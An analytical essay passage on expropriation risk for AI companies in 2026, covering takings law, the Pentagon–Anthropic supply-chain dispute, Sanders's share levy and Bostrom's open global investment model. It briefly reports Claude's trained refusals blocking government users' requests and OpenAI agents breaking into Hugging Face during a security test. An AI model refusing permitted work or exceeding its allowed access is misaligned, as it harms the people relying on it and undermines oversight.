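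American courts sometimes treat a payment for permission as a taking. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held that when officials demand money for a building permit, the demand must be closely connected and roughly proportionate to the harm the building would do. That rule covers land, but in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court considered a requirement that raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, before they could sell the rest. Eight justices agreed that this was a taking, even though growers could have avoided it by selling their grapes for other uses.

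The government had relied on *Monsanto*, in which the Court let it demand safety data from companies that wanted to sell pesticides. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". An advanced chip bound for China is more like a pesticide than a raisin, and nobody has a constitutional right to export one. But Monsanto's data helped officials judge how dangerous its product was, whereas a 25% payment does not make a chip safer in Chinese hands. A company could therefore make a serious argument that the payment is unlawful.

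Nvidia is best placed to make that argument but also has the most to lose, because it would have to sue the agency that grants its licences, and a victory might only lead the agency to refuse them. Its competitors and shareholders would struggle to show that they had the right to sue on its behalf. British Marconi's directors similarly had no seizure to challenge in 1919, because they had agreed to sell.

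The government's bargaining power depends on companies believing that it might refuse. Nvidia could easily believe this, because many people in Washington wanted to stop its sales to China altogether. It was harder for Intel to believe, because the government did not want its main domestic chipmaker to fail. That may be why Shapiro hinted at other consequences.

Investors who expect the government to demand shares for money it has already promised will also value the next grant less and ask for payment before they build. If the government gives a company a $1 billion grant and later takes $1 billion of shares in return, it has only bought shares, and the money would not persuade the company to build a factory that was not already worth building.

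## American AI companies in 2026

The US government obtained shares from Intel and a share of revenue from Nvidia. It also wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the shares of the largest AI companies, and in November, California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

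### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could choose and attack a target without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted these limits for two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

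That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, which is mostly undisputed.

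On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to switch. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

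The government had never promised to keep buying Claude. But Anthropic had built a version for national security users on terms the Pentagon had accepted, and the Pentagon demanded different terms once it was using the product.

### The threat to compel a sale

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other work. The company still gets paid, so such an order is closer to a forced sale than to a seizure. The act's original power to requisition property, which Truman's officials had thought too slow for the steel mills, lapsed in 1953. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to make developers report on their most powerful AI models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

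The act might not have given Hegseth what he wanted. Federal rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same software under a different contract, since nothing in the software enforced Anthropic's usage policy for military customers.

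Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic or to designate it a supply-chain risk. He chose the designation, so no judge had to rule on the threat to use the Act. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the company's case in California, later noted that the two threats were inconsistent, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger.

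### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made the designation under two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
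| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. But its records showed no concern that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the memo justifying the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

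She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, and that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The same kind of argument had defeated Truman in the steel case. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

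Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, attributed it to a contract dispute rather than to retaliation, as Lin had. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his argument at length. He argued that the Pentagon had kept giving Anthropic work even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Amodei finally refused the contract term.

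The judges disagreed about motive partly because they were reviewing different measures. Katsas had to consider only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, and a customer that cannot get the terms it wants will often look for another supplier. Lin blocked a wider ban, under which a company that makes boots for the army would have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department. A contract dispute does not explain that requirement, so the evidence of retaliation is much stronger for the wider ban than for the exclusion Katsas upheld.

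### A supplier's control of its model

The hold-up problem can also work against a government. Once the armed forces build a model into their systems, they cannot replace it quickly. The Pentagon, for example, gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. A supplier could use that time to press its own demands. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during one.

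The evidence before Lin did not support Michael's warning. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model it has already delivered. It can only supply a new model, and the Pentagon tests that model and decides when to install it. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

Katsas relied on a different kind of control that does not require access after delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had more than once blocked government users' requests. In a 2025 case that the government often cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.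 Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned that use, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

A military buyer has good reason to worry about unpredictable refusals. But developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. If such training can make a product a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could use the same law against almost any AI company it falls out with. CCIA, a technology trade association, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

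Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion. At the hearing in May she had called it "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

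### The cost to Anthropic

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, many of them worried about being associated with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no evidence against these estimates.

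Most of that loss had not happened by August, because Lin had temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company had kept its federal contracts. Lin replied that this was because of her order.

Her explanation is probably right about the wider ban, but her order did not cover the section 4713 designation. The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend that designation in April and described the financial risk to Anthropic as relatively contained, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Anthropic's valuation rose while the designation was in force. Investors seem to have thought that the company could do without the Pentagon as a customer, but losing every customer that also sells to the Pentagon would have been far more serious.

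The government's lawyers have described the section 3252 designation more narrowly than Hegseth did. They told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for other work, and in some cases to write software for the military, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But a contractor that can easily buy a rival's model has little reason to risk its military work by relying on that distinction. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

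Anthropic got an order stopping most of the government's measures but no money for the business it had already lost, whereas the thrifts in *Winstar* won only money.

### A levy of half the shares

Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, released on 18 June, would impose a one-time levy requiring companies with more than $200 million a year in AI-related receipts to hand over half their stock without payment. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication, lists data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics among the activities that count as AI-related, so the bill would reach well beyond the developers of AI models.

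Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interest in the AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*, published before the bill's text, reports that the government would also get voting shares, equal representation on each board and the power to block decisions that would harm the public.

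Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion. He expects it to pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion. A payment of $1,000 to each of roughly 340 million Americans would leave little of this for the health care, education and housing that the fund is also meant to support. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. Otherwise the fund would have to sell some of its shares every year.

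Sanders mainly argues that AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, images and conversations, so humanity should share in the wealth. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, making a similar point about the source of the models' knowledge. This is a reasonable case for sharing the gains, but it does not explain why the public should get half. Sanders also wants elected government, rather than a few billionaires, to decide how the technology develops.

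*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, compares the proposed fund to those of Norway and Alaska. Both of those funds grew out of income from publicly owned oil, and Norway's bought its foreign shares at market prices. The bill would take shares from people who had already paid for them, so it has more in common with the nationalisations of the 1970s than with either fund.

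The levy is a clear case of time inconsistency. Investors may keep building after it if they expect no more levies. But suppose they are considering a data centre that costs 100 and will return 150. If they expect the government to take half of that too, leaving them with 75, they will not build it. The companies are still raising enormous sums for computing power, so a loss of trust would hurt the United States more than it hurt Germany, which did not want any new reactors.

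Analysts told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work abroad. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with such a large stake would have a strong incentive never to let the companies fail. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, but if share prices fell, the annual payments would shrink and voters would notice. The government would also regulate companies whose profits it relied on, which could make it slower to stop a dangerous product.

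Sanders wants to take decisions about AI away from billionaires, but the president would nominate the commission's members. If the law had been in force during the Anthropic dispute in February 2026, Trump's nominees might have held half the seats on Anthropic's board, and Hegseth might not have needed a designation.

Roll Call (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It had not passed by early December. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

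### A small stake as insurance

Public ownership of part of the industry has support beyond Sanders. In June, Trump talked about public stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI has reportedly offered the government 5%. A 5% stake in each of the companies covered by Sanders's estimate would be worth about $700 billion in total and, at the same payout rate, would pay each American about $100 a year.

A company might offer such a stake as political insurance, hoping that voters who receive something from AI will be less keen to take the rest. Giving up 5% to avoid losing 50% benefits the owners only if it lowers the chance of the larger loss by about ten percentage points or more. That could be worthwhile for a company that considers a levy fairly likely, but not for one that puts the chance at 3%.

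The stake would do little to reduce the government's financial incentive to expropriate. In the earlier plant example, seizure would gain the state 16.5 a year if it had no stake, 15.4 if it already received 5% of the after-tax profit, and about 5.3 if it received half.

The companies' protection would therefore depend on political support. Annual payments could give voters a reason to defend the companies' profits, but they could also lead voters to ask why the public owns only 5%. Even after the government received the shares, a later Congress could still impose a levy. A company that wanted firmer protection would have to get a contract in return for the shares.

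### Safety review and liability

Governments can also limit AI companies' profits by delaying a product or making its developer pay for harm. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order on reviewing AI models before their release. Executive orders direct federal agencies. As the steel case showed, an order could not by itself require private companies in general to wait for approval. But the government can make its purchases conditional on a review, and after Anthropic's experience a company with federal customers might hesitate to refuse one.

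In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

A suit like this is ordinary law enforcement, and making a company pay for the harm it causes is not expropriation. But even if federal officials promised investors that they would leave AI profits alone, California could still sue or regulate the companies. To prevent that, Congress would have to override state law, and the promise would then protect companies from rules that many people consider necessary.

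### The soft nationalisation forecast

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, predicted "soft nationalization" of American AI companies. They thought full public ownership was unlikely because it would be costly and could slow the companies down. They expected the government to gain control gradually, through regulation, contracts and other policy tools, as AI became more important to national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further the same year in *Situational Awareness*, predicting some form of government project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028.

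| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under section 4713 | Upheld; request for rehearing undecided on 20 November |
| Federal ban on Anthropic, and ban on contractors' dealings with it | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Defense Production Act order to Anthropic | Threatened in February; Hegseth chose the designations |
| Levy of half the shares | Proposed in a bill |
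| 5% stake in OpenAI | Reported offer |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed in November |

Events have partly supported Cheng and Katzke's forecast. Officials tried to influence an AI company through contracts and procurement law while leaving its owners and managers in place, and the government's stake in Intel is a similar case. But "growing control" is so vague that many different events could satisfy it, and the government's most important action in 2026 was to push a company away. The government also wanted to remove a developer's restrictions on dangerous uses, although people often expect government control of AI to bring more caution.

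The government had little reason to take over Anthropic, since it could buy models from rivals that accepted its terms. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Competition therefore protects AI companies from seizure but leaves each of them with less bargaining power. Anthropic's position was stronger with Mythos, a new model with unusually advanced cybersecurity abilities. In April, while its lawsuits continued, the company and White House officials were discussing how to work together on the model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

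### Investors' reaction

Anthropic's rising valuation suggests that its investors did not expect the government to ruin it, but it is weaker evidence that they saw no risk of expropriation. If investors saw a 10% chance of losing half their shares, they would value a company only 5% less, and nobody could detect so small a discount when AI valuations were rising fast. Investors might also accept quite a high risk of seizure if the possible profits were large enough, as Hajzler found with mining and oil.

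Anthropic told Lin that investors had raised concerns like those of its customers, and Values-Led Investors joined a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit. Investors who back an AI company's lawsuit show concern about arbitrary treatment by the government, but they do not necessarily expect it to take their shares.

Risk warnings in share-sale filings cannot settle the matter either. Companies list as many dangers as they can, partly so that shareholders cannot later accuse them of hiding one, and they rarely say how likely each danger is. Better evidence would come from what investors demand before they commit money. Arms makers in 1940 would not build until Congress granted fast tax write-offs, and utilities in 1957 would not build until Congress capped their liability. AI companies were raising far more money in 2026 without any federal guarantee against expropriation.

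## Bostrom's proposal to protect AI investors from expropriation

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed giving AI companies a federal guarantee, though they raised money without one in 2026. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) had warned that advanced AI could endanger humanity. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) tentatively suggests leaving the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to companies whose shares almost anyone in the world can buy. By AGI he means AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. His proposal is an alternative to a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project or an international laboratory like CERN.

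### The open global investment model

In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company, AGI Corp, sells its shares on the stock market. Foreign citizens and governments, including those of strategic rivals, may buy them, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. Some shares carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, so the founders can keep control. The shares with more votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI safety. Bostrom also describes a version with several competing companies, which is closer to the present situation.

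| The host government would promise not to | The host government could still |
|---|---|
| Nationalise the company | Block unsafe products, or halt work on more advanced models until they meet safety standards |
| Impose special punitive taxes on it | Collect ordinary taxes |
| Force foreign shareholders to sell | Vet staff and demand protection against spies |

The promise covers most ways of taking profits, but not banning sales. A government could keep all three commitments and still leave shareholders with nothing by refusing to let the company sell its best product. It could also ask for money or shares in return for permission, as the US government did with Nvidia.

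Bostrom prefers property law to a new institution because people have tested it for centuries and AI companies might accept it. He also thinks it would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. It is about 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. But the American project looks more equal by another common measure, the share held by the top 1%. The top 1% of the world's people would hold about 24% of the project, whereas the richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth.

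Anthropic has since moved closer to the model by going public. It offered 825 million shares in November (Anthropic, 2026). The final price of $83 per share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that price, the offered shares were worth about $68 billion, less than 5% of the company.

Owning shares does not give foreigners access to the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and that the company took both models offline. Bostrom expects such restrictions and accepts that rival states would have reason to keep building their own AI.

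### Why investors have to believe it beforehand

Bostrom wants investors to be confident in advance that they will be protected. A promise that nobody believed would achieve little, even if the government later kept it, because companies would still pay more for capital and rival states would still race.

Rival states are much harder to reassure than ordinary investors. A pension fund that sees a 10% chance of losing its shares can pay 10% less for them. But if China slowed its own AI projects because it owned part of AGI Corp, and the United States then took China's shares, China would lose both the money and several years of research. Bostrom concedes that shares alone would not persuade rivals to give up their projects at present, though he thinks they might make the race a little less urgent.

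The guarantee would also be hardest to keep if the technology succeeded and AGI profits became enormous.

### More exposed than arms makers

American arms makers such as Lockheed Martin have stayed in private hands even though the government is their main customer and regulates them closely. Bostrom credits their lobbying, their hiring of former officials, and their spreading of factories across important political districts. He expects AGI companies to be more vulnerable to expropriation. They could earn far larger profits, matter more to national security, and employ few people for their size, and voters might blame them for unemployment.

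The history of war profits supports this comparison and suggests another reason. The government let arms makers keep their factories but took back some of their profits by renegotiating contracts, which was easy because it was the customer. An AGI company would probably earn most of its money from private customers, so a government that wanted those profits would need a tax or a stake in the company.

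Bostrom's single-company version would increase the risk of expropriation. He suggests that governments could help AGI Corp by letting it buy its competitors and by restricting their access to chips. This would leave more profit for a government to take. It would also remove the protection that Anthropic had in 2026, when the Pentagon could buy models from other companies and had little need to seize one.

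### Pledges and lobbying

The easiest of Bostrom's assurance measures to adopt is a pledge by political leaders to respect the company's property, made when the company is founded and repeated periodically. A government that broke an informal pledge would suffer some embarrassment, though a newly elected one might not. Even Intel's signed grant agreement did not stop the US government from renegotiating within a year.

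Pledges are worth more if both main parties make them, but in June 2026 President Trump and Senator Sanders both favoured partial government ownership of AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bostrom would ideally put the commitments into law. In *Monsanto*, a statutory guarantee gave the company a claim to compensation that an official's speech would not have.

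Companies can also lobby against nationalisation. A government that ignored a company would risk losing donations and votes, especially if the company employed many people. Political allies sometimes help, as Kennecott's did in Chile. But lobbying may only get the company better terms. Nvidia's chief executive helped arrange the sale of H200 chips to China, and the government still asked for 25% of the revenue.

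### Holding companies and treaties

Oil and mining companies often own their assets through companies in other countries, and Bostrom suggests that an AGI company could do the same with some of its intellectual property. If the American government seized the business at home, the foreign company would still own that intellectual property and might be able to sue under an investment treaty. In *Charanne*, the arbitrators accepted two foreign companies as investors even though, according to Spain, Spaniards controlled them.

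The American government could easily defeat this arrangement by blocking the transfer. Chinese officials reversed the sale of Manus even though the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore. If the American government acted after the transfer, it might owe damages, but a determined state can put off paying for a long time, as Spain has.

Treaties have a further weakness in the United States, where a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in domestic courts. Bostrom acknowledged this in an August 2025 revision of his paper. He also noted that Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in writing to continue their atomic cooperation after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended this cooperation, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

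He therefore puts more trust in the Fifth Amendment, which also protects foreign owners and which Congress cannot repeal alone. This preference is reasonable for outright seizure, but the amendment offers much less protection against taxes and regulation, as the owners of breweries and gold mines discovered.

### Data centres and models abroad

An AGI company could also build some of its data centres in other countries, so that a government seizing the company would get only part of it. In the earlier plant example, the state gained 16.5 a year by seizing the whole plant. If 40% of the business were abroad and out of reach, and the state lost all its former tax revenue, the gain would fall to 6.9. About 69% of the business would have to be abroad to eliminate the gain.

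Bostrom would also keep model weights abroad. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Unlike a chip, the weights can be in many places at once. A foreign copy would let the company continue elsewhere after a seizure, but it would not stop the government from using the copy at home.

The American government could prevent much of this by refusing export licences for the chips. It would lose little if it did so before the data centres were built.

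Moving assets abroad also exposes them to pressure from the new host government. A data centre is a sunk investment like a copper mine, so the host can raise taxes, charge more for electricity or demand access to the models. Bostrom counts this partly as an advantage, because foreign governments could seize local data centres if the United States broke its promise. That threat might deter Washington, but if it failed, shareholders could lose their property in both places. Hosts can use such leverage quickly. China banned exports from Nexperia's plants there four days after the Dutch government intervened.

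Spreading data centres across several host countries would limit the damage any one of them could do. It would also give more governments a chance to steal the model weights or let someone else steal them, so Bostrom would disperse the data centres only as far as security allowed.

### A foreign off-switch

The most unusual measure would give foreign governments the power to halt data centres in the United States. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages. The data centres would run only while they received enough of these messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could halt the data centres by withholding theirs, but five could not.

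The switch would make seizure less attractive because the government might take over a data centre that no longer worked. To defeat it, engineers would have to remove or replace the hardware that checked the messages. The harm to the country would depend on how long that took and how badly it needed the computing power in the meantime. The government could also forbid the switch before it was installed.

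Bostrom's scheme could provoke the expropriation it is meant to prevent. In the Anthropic dispute, a Pentagon official warned that the company might disable its model during a military operation. The evidence did not support him, but Bostrom's scheme would let a group of foreign states shut down AI systems on which the armed forces might depend. The government would then have strong reasons to seize the data centres and remove the shutdown switch, and a court might well regard the seizure as a legitimate security measure.

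The countries holding the keys would also hesitate to use them. If they had invested heavily in AGI Corp, halting its data centres would reduce the value of their own shares. As with the American threat to withdraw aid from Sri Lanka, they would also lose their leverage once they carried out the threat.

### Influential shareholders

Bostrom emphasizes letting political and economic elites invest, because they would have a personal reason to oppose expropriation. He compares this to multinationals that bring in prominent local families as partners when they build in countries with unreliable courts. A government that took the company would have to anger some of its own supporters or find a way to compensate only them.

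Some evidence suggests that the state itself can be a useful partner. In *Minority Rules*, James and Vaaler (2018) examined 1,373 investment projects announced in 95 countries between 1990 and 2012. They measured a project's risk by how much of its funding came from shares rather than loans. Unstable government policy raised this measure, but by less when the state owned a minority stake, and by the least when that stake was between 21% and 40%. States may also have chosen to join safer projects, which would produce a similar pattern.

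OpenAI has suggested a much smaller stake of 5%. Altman wanted all the leading AI companies to give the US government a stake of this size, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). If the study's findings apply here, a 5% stake would reassure investors less than a larger one.

Wide share ownership would do less to win over ordinary voters. Suppose Sanders's levy took half of everyone's AI shares and paid each American $1,000 a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5%, those payments would be worth $20,000, so only people with more than $40,000 of AI shares would lose. Sanders estimates that the companies are worth about $14 trillion, and the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares that Americans hold in public companies. Even if Americans owned all the AI shares, in the same proportions, the other 99% would have about $19,000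 each on average, and most of them would gain from the levy. Any protection would therefore have to come from the influence of rich shareholders rather than the number of small ones.

Foreign ownership could make expropriation more tempting, because foreign shareholders cannot vote in US elections. If they owned 60% of AGI Corp, a levy of half the shares would transfer 30% of the company's value from them to the United States. Their governments could retaliate, but Washington might single out shareholders from one unpopular country, and other countries might not object. British Marconi owned only about 18% of American Marconi in 1919, less than Bostrom's suggested limit for one country, and the Navy still considered that too much.

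### Whether Washington can guarantee anything

Algon's summary of the debate, *Open Global Investment* (2025), groups the objections into claims that the model wouldn't work, wouldn't do enough, or would have bad side effects. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that the model could not work because President Trump had left the United States unable to make any credible guarantee.

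Bostrom called this an overstatement. He pointed out that foreigners still wanted American assets and that the yield on 30-year government bonds was not very high by historical standards, although it had been rising since 2020. A bond's yield is the annual return lenders require, and it tends to rise when they doubt the borrower will repay. He suggested that investors might distrust the US government's other commitments while trusting it to pay its debts and respect property law.

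Low government bond yields are poor evidence that shares in a strategic company are safe from expropriation. The United States borrows constantly, so missing a bond payment would immediately raise the cost of all its borrowing. Taking half of an AI company would not automatically do so, and it might even reassure bondholders by giving the government more money to repay them. Spain's bond yields fell sharply while it was cutting solar investors' income and contesting their claims. Yields also depend on inflation and on what other safe investments are available. Another participant in the discussion said he owned American assets even though he did not trust the government, because a crash there would bring down everyone else too.

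Bostrom's narrower point is stronger. A plan based on property and contract law has a better record than one based on a new treaty, because American courts have made the government pay for broken contracts many times. The evidence for this comes from these court cases, not from the bond market.

Share prices are more relevant, and Anthropic's were high. The company had expected to sell at $70 to $78 a share, and the stock rose on its first day after the largest share offering on record, according to Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026). Buyers paid 6% more than the top of that range even though they knew the government had already acted against the company twice that year. But as with Anthropic's earlier valuations, a modest risk of expropriation would lower the price too little for anyone to notice. The price of insurance against expropriation,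 if anyone sold it for these shares, would be a better guide to that risk.

Another critic doubted that the model could work in China, where property rights are weaker. Bostrom answered that this made a Chinese version less likely, not less desirable. That is a fair distinction, but the assurances are meant to make the promise believable, and a country that cannot do that cannot really adopt the model.

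### Rewards for raising the risk

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected that the plan would give huge rewards to founders and early investors who had made human extinction more likely. He said he had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to contribute to that risk. The company's value has since risen 1,500-fold, though later share issues would have diluted an early investor's stake.

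Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating the gains of people who invested under the existing rules. He thought praise and blame might be a better response to what they had done. He would also allow higher taxes, for example an extra ten percentage points on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP. Only tax rates approaching 100% would be incompatible with his model.

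This leaves a wide gap between a tax that Bostrom would accept and one that he would call confiscatory. If a government promised only to avoid "punitive" taxes, investors and officials could disagree for years about whether a 60% rate was punitive. It would be clearer to agree on a rate at the start. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser note that a government whose contracts were secure could tax a constant share of earnings, with a proper allowance for capital costs, or sell in advance the right to develop a resource. Either method would give the public a large share without discouraging efficient investment. But they acknowledge that many governments cannot make such a contract secure.

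An agreed tax would not satisfy Dai completely, because it would treat careful and reckless companies alike. Another participant suggested a liability rule proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, under which the owner of an AI system that caused harm would pay

(M + H) × F^N

Here H is the harm to the victims, and the government sets M and F in advance. N is how many of eight aggravating conditions, such as deception by the AI or negligent monitoring by its owner, contributed to the harm. If H were $1 billion, M $100 million, F 2 and N 3, the company would owe $8.8 billion. Investors would know the rule before investing, so applying it would not break a promise. But a company could pay only as much as its assets and insurance covered, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

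### The case for a pause

Some critics want governments to stop the development of AGI until researchers can show that it is safe. Bostrom agreed that his model was presumably not the right one for that purpose, and said he thought AI was more likely to be aligned with human values than shut down. He argued that the model allows for caution because either the company or the host government could refuse to release a dangerous system, whereas in a government project only the government could. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, replied that an international agreement not to build such systems would deal with the danger more directly.

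Bostrom's views on timing make the question a practical one. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes a later paper of his as a case for "cautious acceleration", summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers moved quickly at first and slowed near the end, the delay would come after investors had spent most of their money but before they had earned much of it back.

Even a temporary pause would be expensive for an AI company's shareholders. At a discount rate of 10%, postponing all of the company's profits by five years would reduce their present value by 38%, so shareholders would have almost as much reason to fight the pause as to fight a levy of half their shares. Bostrom wants the shareholders to include politicians and other powerful people so that they will defend the company against expropriation, but they would also have a financial reason to oppose a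 pause.

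## Why the promise is harder when the technology could kill everyone

Bostrom would have the host government give up nationalisation, punitive taxes and forced sales but keep the power to halt unsafe AI development. Investors would like broader protection. A government could promise not to take ownership without paying, not to tax AI companies more heavily than others, and not to stop the technology. Each promise is harder to keep when the technology might kill everyone, but for different reasons.

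### What a small risk is worth

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, in 2025 terms. Officials use this figure to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. It represents what people would pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

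For about 340 million Americans, removing a 0.1% risk of extinction is therefore worth

340 million × 0.001 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.8 trillion

or $14,200 each. At a discount rate of 5%, the damage to the government's reputation would have to cost the country about $240 billion a year, forever, to outweigh that. Sanders's estimate implies that the AI companies are worth about $14 trillion, so a halt that removed a 0.3% risk would be worth more than the whole industry.

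This is a rough estimate. The department uses its figure for transport rules and projects, and the figure may not apply to a risk as large as 0.1%. The calculation also leaves out foreigners and future generations, and counting them would make the benefit larger. But a halt can also lead to deaths. If the technology would have prevented 100,000 American deaths a year, each year of delay would cost $1.4 trillion by the same method, and a halt would stop being worthwhile after a little over three years. A halt in one country also removes only part of the risk if developers elsewhere continue. If it removed a fifth of the risk, the benefit would be about $1 trillion.

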